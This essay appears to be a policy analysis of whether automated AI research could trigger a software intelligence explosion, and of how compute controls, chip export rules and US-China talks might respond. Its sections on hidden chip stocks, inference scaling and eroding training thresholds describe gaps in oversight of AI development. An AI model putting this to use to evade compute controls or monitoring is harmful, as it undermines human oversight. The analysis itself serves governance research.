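In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating once AI systems do all AI research. The main obstacle is that good ideas get harder to find.

Their test is a number, *r*, which measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, where efficiency means how much work a given amount of compute can do. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If the number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency, and they never duplicate one another's work, each doubling of effort takes

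2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the previous one. When *r* is 2, each takes half as long, and progress soon becomes extremely fast. At 1 the pace stays constant, and at 0.5 each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer, so progress fades. Values just above 1 give a rather gentle acceleration. At 1.2, efficiency has to rise 64-fold before the time per doubling halves.

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, collects them and adds a new one. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) bases its estimate on computer vision.

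| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of software (Eth and Davidson) | None | 1 to 4 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

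Most of the ranges include 1, so these data can't show whether progress would accelerate. They also come from a period when researchers' compute grew every year. Some of the apparent return to research effort may come from bigger experiments, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow.

Eth and Davidson consider this kind of bottleneck. Training a system from scratch takes months, and finding better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of compute. They argue that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training runs and experiments in the past, so both could keep speeding up. If efficiency triples, an experiment that took three weeks takes one, provided its size stays the same. But experiments may not get faster if each generation of models needs larger ones than the last.

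Suggested precautions against software-only acceleration include watching for early signs of it and having strong technical safeguards in place before a company automates its research. A company could do both on its own, so people who take software-only acceleration seriously don't necessarily put compute controls first.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. In economic terms, how much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and compute. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example by improving the choice of what to test. If σ is below 1, extra thinking eventually achieves almost nothing without extra compute.

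*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which makes a software explosion at least possible.

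Whitfill and Wu then counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its total compute, because testing an idea for a very large model may itself require a large experiment. That number grows slowly because frontier models keep getting bigger. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless they get extra experiments. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

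The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. If the true ratio was constant, getting its size wrong would have little effect on the results, but if it changed over the decade, both could be invalid. The second result is especially sensitive to such a change because it practically assumes that the number of frontier experiments stayed the same.

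If experiments are the bottleneck in AI progress, limits on compute become more effective once AI can do the research, because thinking is then abundant and chips are the scarce input. If thinking can replace experiments, limits on experiments become much less effective, and a government has to limit how many AI researchers a company can run.

### Two estimates from 2026

Tadepalli objects that in simple models, enough weak researchers are equivalent to one brilliant one. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

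An intelligence explosion requires AI's capability and efficiency to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but progress still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, so each gets less compute.

Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks behind them. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people, and the returns are 3.45. Both estimates of returns have wide margins of error. They both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs.

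Tadepalli says the 49 per cent figure reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs and is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Among the fifth of simulations where it was slowest, none produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those where it was fastest. His model may overstate how easily an explosion could happen because it leaves out compute for experiments, the possible bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Leaving out AI whose research judgement is better than any human's may have the opposite effect.

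He suggests that governments wanting to slow AI should slow efficiency first. Cutting it by about 6 per cent would bring the returns down to 1 on his central estimate, but at the top of his range the cut would have to be about 60 per cent. This gives some support to Plan A's restraints on algorithms, but nobody could set the right limit without much better measurements.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes each time AI gets a little better. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their estimate, research inputs and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Multiplying the compute behind a model by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to its score, and better algorithms should have the same effect. Progress then sustains itself if each point makes research more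 productive by about

1 / 6.5 ≈ 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic staff went from seeing uncertain gains from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the gain per point may be even lower.

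But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have brought a 19 per cent gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Staff surveys may not help much in detecting it, because Anthropic's staff have reported gains far larger than the speed-up METR measured.

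Acceleration could also stop by itself. AI may be much better at improving the parts of AI development where answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Suppose a training run has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free. The run then costs about half as much, and it can't get much cheaper until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and for a few months it could look exactly like the start of an explosion.

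### How quickly a training threshold wears out

Even without an intelligence explosion, better algorithms make fixed compute limits less effective over time, and estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. In the table below, the second row covers training runs as large as those of the leading companies, and the sixfold rate is a hypothetical example of faster progress.

| What improves | Yearly gain | Fall in compute needed after two years |
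|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small runs | 1.5 times | 2.3-fold |
| Initial training, largest runs | 2.5 times | 6-fold |
| Initial training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times | 9-fold |
| The whole development process | 3.5 times | 12-fold |
| Illustration of faster progress | 6 times | 36-fold |
| The whole development process, newer estimate | 10 times | 100-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues report all of these except the illustration. Tripling becomes roughly sixfold growth if AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast, and METR's findings at Anthropic imply a speed-up of about that size in overall progress. The estimates differ partly because the higher ones include improvements made after the initial training. Estimates for models since 2024 are especially uncertain because companies no longer publish how much compute they used.

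Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could get the same result two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or roughly 3,600 chips. At the sixfold rate, the developer would need 2.8 × 10^24 operations, or about 900 chips. Those 900 chips would draw around 0.6 megawatts, compared with more than 20 for the original 32,000, and a grid operator would hardly notice that load.

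How much gains in algorithmic efficiency matter for a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If a government only wants to know who the leading developers are, a fixed threshold works for years, because the leaders' training runs keep growing. But if it wants to keep a dangerous capability out of general use, it has to lower the threshold by the same factor as the efficiency gain. Each reduction brings in more developers, including universities and small companies.

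Small developers may benefit less than the average rate suggests. The group that produced the first two rows of the table found that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which the available compute caps the gains from better algorithms, so a developer whose compute stayed fixed would eventually stop improving. Reality is probably somewhere between this case and equal gains at every scale, which would make compute limits last longer than a simple threefold rate implies.

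### What hidden chips could do

Better algorithms also make undeclared chips more dangerous. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss about 1.5 per cent of the world's chips. If a hidden stock is a fraction *h* of today's total, and efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, the hidden chips can do what the whole of today's stock can do after

*t* = ln(1/*h*) / ln *a* years.

With *h* at 1.5 per cent, that takes about 3.8 years if efficiency triples each year, and 2.3 years at the sixfold rate.

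No single company has all the world's chips, so a hidden project could catch up with today's leading companies sooner. If a leading company had a tenth of the world's stock, the hidden chips would match what that company can do now after about 1.7 years of tripling.

These calculations assume that the world's researchers keep discovering better algorithms at the usual speed and that the hidden project can use all of them, which would be true if open research continued. Plan A estimates that a covert project would need a decade or more to reach an intelligence explosion. This is compatible with the calculations because the plan removes their main assumption by slowing algorithmic research everywhere. A secret project would then have to make many of its own discoveries with few chips and few people. If a project with 1.5 per cent of the chips took ten years to match today's total, efficiency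 would be growing by only about 1.5 times a year, which is also the estimate for small training runs.

The two estimates also have different end points. Nobody knows whether matching today's total compute would be enough for an intelligence explosion, and if it isn't, a hidden project would take longer to reach one than the formula gives.

Plan A's estimate therefore depends on slowing discovery as much as on finding chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that holding back algorithms while chips multiply could make a breakthrough more dangerous, because there would be more hardware to run it on and more easy improvements left to find. Another thought a small laboratory was unlikely to make such a breakthrough because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no source for the figure. If the figure is roughly right, hidden chips are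 a smaller problem than the formula implies, but if it is badly wrong, limiting the number of chips in the world looks safer than limiting discovery, as Plan A does.

### More compute each time a model runs

Compute thresholds are based on the compute used in training. Developers can also improve results by using more compute when a model runs, letting it reason for longer or try many answers and pick the best. OpenAI's o1 model made this practice, called inference scaling, prominent in late 2024.

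Figures from Cunningham and colleagues give a rough exchange rate between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. Ten times as much training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points, and using 16 to 35 per cent more compute to run the model raises it by about one point. A developer with a tenth of its rivals' training compute could therefore match their scores by using roughly 9 to 90 times as much compute to run its models. The underlying estimates are from 2023 and combine different tasks, and Tadepalli would object that many copies of a weak system don't add up to a strong one. Still, the figures suggest that a developer could stay below a training threshold and get similar results by using more compute to run its models.

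Toby Ord argued in 2025 that rapid growth in spending on running models would undermine governance based on training-compute thresholds. He argued that it would also make stolen or openly published weights less dangerous, because whoever had them would need many chips to get the best results. In January 2025, Ryan Kidd noted that the first human-level systems might be so expensive to run that a company couldn't immediately deploy huge numbers of them.

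Ord thought the effects would be harder to predict if companies used the extra compute internally to train their next models. For example, a model might reason at length about thousands of problems, and its successor might learn from the answers. A compute threshold would then work only if it also counted the compute used to produce those answers.

Companies are already moving compute towards running models for their own research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, presumably from a very small base. As this shift continues, governments will learn less from a rule about training runs and more from the total number of chips a company controls. The shift also makes export controls and caps on running speed, like Aguirre's, more useful. A sensible reporting rule would cover a developer's total compute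 and what it was used for, as well as the size of its largest training run.

### If algorithms matter more than chips

A reader commenting on Hobbhahn's post took this possibility further and thought he was severely underestimating open-source AI. The reader argued that the large companies' lead in compute might grow for a while, but AI would speed up the search for better algorithms, which leak more easily than model weights. The reader also asked what an international ban on large training runs would achieve if open models already released needed only a little more training to become dangerous.

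Other comments gave examples. One said that DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1's release, probably without stealing its weights. Another linked to Sky-T1, an open reasoning model trained with $450 of compute. The $450 paid only for further training of an existing open model, so the example supports the reader's worry about models already in circulation better than the worry about new algorithms.

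A second commenter replied that governance is more or less useless if algorithms dominate, timelines are short and nearly anyone can train superintelligence. In this commenter's view, planners should mostly ignore such worlds, even if they think them likely. The first commenter was about 80 per cent sure that we live in one and didn't want to give up in 80 per cent of cases. The first commenter wanted people to find ways to measure how closely our world fits that description, and to plan for it.

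The second commenter answered that governments can't govern AI unless they can control who creates it, since powerful AI systems could otherwise form states within a state. If AI progress depended mainly on algorithms, this commenter would keep only the most minimal governance and focus on alignment and on making the world easier to defend, especially against biological attacks. The first reader later leaned towards a different answer, in which people agree to inspect one another through decentralised contracts that protect their privacy.

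It makes sense to ignore a possible world if nothing anyone does there would help, but the second commenter's own suggestions, alignment and defence, would help in worlds where chips don't matter. It would be more accurate to say that someone who can only work on chip controls should plan for worlds where chips matter, while someone who could also work on alignment or defence should not discount the other worlds.

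Both commenters also treat dependence on hardware as nearly all or nothing. Even if a company with hundreds of thousands of chips achieved an intelligence explosion through software alone, governments could still find the chips and limit their use. Chip controls fail only when a dangerous system needs so little hardware that governments can't find it. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run that needs 32,000 H100s today would fit on 100 of them after about five years. It would take about three years at the sixfold rate and about 14 at the rate for small runs. Today's largest runs don't produce superintelligence, so even the five-year figure doesn't show that anyone could train one on 100 chips by then.

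The first reader's proposal to measure the problem is the better response, and work from 2026 shows what to measure. Tadepalli thinks the most valuable figure would be how quickly the leading models become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish that rate, along with how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best test of the bottleneck would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, but would bear directly on the question that Whitfill and Wu's two results left open.

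## Whether governments will act in time

Even if AI progress depends on hardware and enough years remain to build controls on it, imposing those controls is mostly a job for governments. Many planners with short timelines assume that governments won't do it in time. This assumption often accompanies an early date for AGI, but the two are separate. In his first post, Jurkovic expected AGI by the end of 2027 and also expected the US government to lock down the AI companies before then. Hobbhahn expected researcher-level AI at about the same time and no major change in governance. Someone could also expect AGI in 2045 and still doubt that governments will act in time.

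The length of a timeline and the chance of government action affect each other. If a major government has a 10 per cent chance each year of deciding to act, the chance that it does so is 19 per cent within two years and 65 per cent within ten. But fast progress also alarms people, and if this raised the yearly chance to 30 per cent, the chance within two years would be 51 per cent. So if someone shortens their timeline because AI is improving alarmingly fast, the chance of government action doesn't necessarily fall in proportion.

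### Akash's objection

As a reader called Akash pointed out in the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, this assumption excludes most of the work that could get the US government involved or help it to act well. Akash's alternative plan starts from the premise that technical tools won't be enough while the race continues. It would include:

- demonstrations of dangerous capabilities;
- briefings on misalignment for senior policymakers, given by people chosen in advance who have practised answering counterarguments;
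- plans for what the trailing companies should do if one company gets too far ahead to catch, such as merging with it or making a costly joint appeal to governments;
- emergency preparation, so that governments notice urgent risks and respond well;
- proposals for a government that suddenly becomes much more worried, including an international or national AI project and methods of verifying domestic or international rules.

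Compute controls come in only under the last item, as something to have ready.

Akash also thought people should be very unsure how Washington would react, since ChatGPT had drawn the government into AI faster than most people expected and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had quickly led to the Patriot Act. Congress passed that law within seven weeks, and officials had proposed several of its provisions years earlier. This is a good reason to have proposals ready, but also a warning that a frightened legislature may pass whatever proposals are available. Akash's other example, the ban on TikTok, is now less convincing because President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it.

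One reader replied that any good way out of the tensions AI will cause between states must involve governments. Another thought that if the government suddenly became involved, there would be a chance to pass an AI safety treaty, since the public would probably be alarmed too. This reader thought the United States and China could then agree on one in a few weeks to a year.

Hobbhahn didn't defend his assumption. He welcomed the idea of a second plan, and thought that writing one that relied mainly on governance might show what people working on governance should do first.

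In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without risks such as human extinction. A worried government could use their draft.

### A forecast that helps to make itself true

If most planners assume that governments won't act, and so prepare nothing for them, a government that later becomes willing to act will have no workable proposal to adopt. It will then do nothing or act clumsily, and the assumption will look correct even though the planners helped cause the outcome.

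How serious this circularity is depends on what the planners can influence. Whether a president becomes alarmed about AI depends mostly on events, and a few researchers staying away from Washington won't change that much. Researchers have more influence over whether a usable control exists when that happens, because so few people are working on one. *The Scramble: Getting in Position to Pace the Frontier*, a 2026 essay on what would happen if a president did become alarmed, puts the number of people working seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI at fewer than 100 full-time equivalents. If ten full-time people left this work because they expected governments to do nothing, the field would lose at least a tenth of its workforce.

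Hobbhahn's default scenario includes a fairly active government, since the US military helps to guard the leading project. A government that guards a data centre has decided that what happens inside matters to national security, and it could also send inspectors. It might still pass no major law and sign no treaty, but that is a much more specific forecast than "governments will not react" and needs its own argument.

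### What preparation is worth

None of this shows that preparation is a good use of people's time. If no government ever becomes willing, all of it is wasted. Roughly,

value of preparation = *P* × *G* × *B*

where *P* is the chance of a political opening while a control could still help, *G* is how much the work raises the chance that a usable control is ready at that moment, and *B* is the risk that the control would then remove.

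The numbers below are invented. A team of 20 people can spend a year either preparing a compute control or monitoring AI systems inside companies. The monitoring would lower total risk by 0.3 percentage points. In the first row, *B* is 20 points, about half the gap between Greenblatt's 2025 risk figures for a world with a strong agreement and a world where only a small team inside a company cares.

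| Case | *P* | *G* | *B* | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small chance of an opening | 10% | 30 points | 20 points | 0.60 points |
| A very small chance | 2% | 30 points | 20 points | 0.12 points |
| The government could build the control itself afterwards | 10% | 5 points | 20 points | 0.10 points |
| The opening comes too late to help much | 10% | 30 points | 4 points | 0.12 points |

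In the first case the team should prepare the control, even though there is a nine in ten chance that the work will be wasted. Preparing is better than monitoring whenever an opening is more than 5 per cent likely. In the third case the threshold is 30 per cent, because a year of preparation would mostly save the government some effort, so the team should monitor instead. The second and fourth cases also favour monitoring. Pessimists about governments need to give a probability, because "unlikely" could mean 10 per cent, which favours preparing the control in the first case, or 2 per cent, which favours monitoring.

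The formula treats *P* as fixed, but briefings and demonstrations are meant to raise it. Suppose a usable control would be ready in 20 per cent of openings, and a campaign could raise the chance of an opening from 10 to 15 per cent. The campaign would remove 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2 points, less than monitoring would. If engineers first raised readiness to 50 per cent, the same campaign would remove 0.5 points, more than monitoring would. Campaigners who see that nothing is ready may sensibly do something else, and so may engineers who see no campaign. The same circularity therefore arises between the two groups, even though both calculate correctly.

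A government might also act without a good option. If a hasty law would do real harm, by concentrating power or discrediting later attempts, having a better law ready is worth more than the table shows.

### Whether a plan for a company can leave governments out

The best defence of Hobbhahn is that he was advising AI companies, not governments, and telling a company to sign a treaty with China would be useless. Planning for a bad case is also prudent, since a plan that works without help from governments will still work if they do help.

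I think this defence succeeds for treaties and export rules but covers less than it appears to. Companies can't pass laws, but they can make them easier to pass or enforce. A company can keep records of its compute use that outsiders could check, show officials what its models do before the public sees them, and say publicly that it would accept a binding limit if its rivals were bound too. One item on Akash's list, what trailing companies should do about a runaway leader, is already addressed to companies.

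Hobbhahn's plan includes some work that would raise *P*. He wants companies to publish detailed plans so that governments can criticise them, and he wants researchers to build demonstrations that policymakers understand intuitively, because these can make a seemingly distant problem feel urgent. He puts the demonstrations under evaluations, in his first layer. He doesn't suggest what a government should do once persuaded.

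Researchers who assume governments won't act in time will plan safeguards that don't depend on them, but that assumption doesn't justify obstructing government action.

### Calls for restraint in 2026

By the summer of 2026, staff at the leading AI companies were among those who had signed a letter on "pacing the frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the letter calls for the ability to slow development later, not for a pause now. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

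The letter does not restrict compute, and much of the discussion around it was about other policy tools. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggested an industry consortium under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate at the government's request. The consortium would pay for independent testing and enforce coordinated delays. Hammond would deal with China only after the American companies have solved their own collective action problem. One of several options listed by the AI Futures Project would require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, which would limit how a company uses its chips without limiting how many it has.

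Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August and asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop development outright. He quoted each company's earlier promise to pause and said he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies didn't.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 likewise restricts nothing by itself. In the sequel he preferred limits on capabilities to caps on compute, apart from the chip rules aimed at China. Later in September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit chips. These promises, like the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, let each company decide how far to go.

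### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September the White House announced a channel with China for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, but used the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that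 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Neither government offered to limit its compute. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management, which leaves room for some measures, but a joint cap on training runs would be hard to reconcile with his position.

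The dialogue still improves readiness a little, because officials who already have a channel and have compared testing methods will lose less time in a crisis. The two presidents planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The chip rule of November 2026

One government did restrict compute quite severely. American policy on chips for China had mostly loosened in 2025. The Commerce Department did not enforce President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system published that January. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again in the summer, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the faster H200.

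Then, on 16 November 2026, the department released a rule against Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, where a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo can use more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to finish a run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far tighter than any that applies to American developers.

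The rule also reaches chips that have already left the country. If a foreign data centre later starts renting covered chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, the operator needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This addresses a weakness of ordinary export rules, which apply at the border. Enforcement relies on paperwork, and an exporter whose customer won't disclose whom it serves must be presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In the five countries where the rule adds new licence requirements, American-headquartered companies can still receive chips without a licence if they report monthly.

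How much this slows China depends on how much AI compute it was renting. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If the rule ended all remote access, Shulman's formula gives a delay of about two and a half months for the loss of a quarter of China's compute and about three and a half months for the loss of a third, at fourfold growth a year. The effect could be larger if Chinese companies train their best models on rented chips, or close to nothing if they find front companies that pass the checks.

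Hobbhahn's premise has held up only in part. Two years on, there is no major treaty, and the main promises by American companies remain voluntary. But governments do act on chips, mostly against their rivals. The stated purpose of the November rule is to close a loophole in existing export controls. The rule might lengthen an American lead, which could give time for safety work, but it doesn't require anyone to use the lead that way.

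The rule took effect three days after its release, and operators already serving such companies have 90 days from then to obtain a licence. But deciding on a rule took years. Southeast Asian data centres had been renting chips to Chinese customers in growing numbers since the first export controls of October 2022. The decision is not especially firm either. Before the summit Trump put off still tougher limits, telling reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before his visit, and he suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go on sale there in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Export rules can make it harder to negotiate a joint agreement on compute controls.

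That month, Malaysia's trade minister also said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. This restricts nothing yet, but inspectors would need such a register.

### If a president asked tomorrow

*The Scramble* describes a scenario in which a president frightened of superintelligence calls in the heads of the AI companies. It predicts that what follows would be closer to the Cuban Missile Crisis than to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people who discuss AI treaties tend to have in mind. The treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force, while the crisis lasted thirteen days and left the main decisions to about fifteen people with poor information. In a similar crisis over AI, nobody would have time to set up a technical bureaucracy or agree on definitions with hundreds of experts.

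The writer therefore proposes acting in stages. In the first two to four weeks, the government would settle an interim deal, mostly by executive action. This would give it about three months for a crash programme to build better verification. A durable deal among all nations would follow, with Congress involved, and perhaps later a safe route to superintelligence.

Compute is central to the interim deal. Only a few data centres could host the training runs that matter, so the government would put strict requirements on sites above a certain size. The American companies would sign a voluntary charter and check on one another. Nobody would trust new technical tools yet, so verification would rely on spies, satellites, export data and inspectors. The United States could start without China, since China would, by the writer's estimate, need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the Americans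 had stopped. But the United States shouldn't go far alone. The three months happen to equal Hobbhahn's delay budget, but here every leading company would take them together.

This changes which compute controls deserve work now. The writer would put off elaborate on-chip mechanisms and cryptographic proofs of what a chip has computed, because once a president cares, money and talent will arrive and perhaps make the field a hundred or a thousand times larger. Until then, the writer thinks people should work on what an inspector could use in the first month, such as records of where chips have gone, heat and satellite monitoring of data centres, and inspection procedures. The writer also wants someone to draft the memo for the emergency meeting, and wants prizes to attract people from intelligence and arms control. In the formula above, *G* is small for anything a rich government could quickly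 build for itself.

This is a persuasive way to sort the work, but it assumes that money can replace time, which it often can't. The AI Futures Project allows one to two years to prepare monitoring equipment, so a three-month interim deal would have to last four to eight times as long unless the crash programme went much faster. The writer models that programme on Operation Warp Speed, which helped to produce Covid vaccines within a year. But vaccine makers could draw on many years of earlier research on messenger RNA and coronaviruses. A crash programme for verification may likewise depend on some slow, unfashionable research, which would have to start before the president calls.

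One reader suggested a cruder method that needs almost no research. Training a large model requires very fast connections between racks of chips, so inspectors could walk through the big sites and look for the cables. They would learn nothing useful for stealing a model. However, a country could still use the chips for smaller experiments to improve its algorithms, which is a serious weakness if software drives most AI progress. The reader accepts this because a ban enforced this way would still allow time to develop something better.

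Another reader had trouble thinking of more than a couple of weeks' work that needs doing in advance. Someone else thought all that matters beforehand is whether a person in power decides to start. Both objections are again about *P* and *G*. The second objection seems too strong to me, because the people in the room will ask how they would know whether China was cheating, and a poor answer could end the meeting.

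The most delicate part of the plan is its timing. The writer would pause just before AI systems begin improving themselves without restraint. There is no political will to pause now, so the writer doesn't propose it. A reader objected that pausing at once is simpler and more robust than agreeing to pause later at exactly the right moment. One of the president's unanswered questions, according to the writer, is how anyone would know that the moment had come. METR's report on Anthropic comes closest so far to measuring this, and METR could produce it only because Anthropic gave it access.
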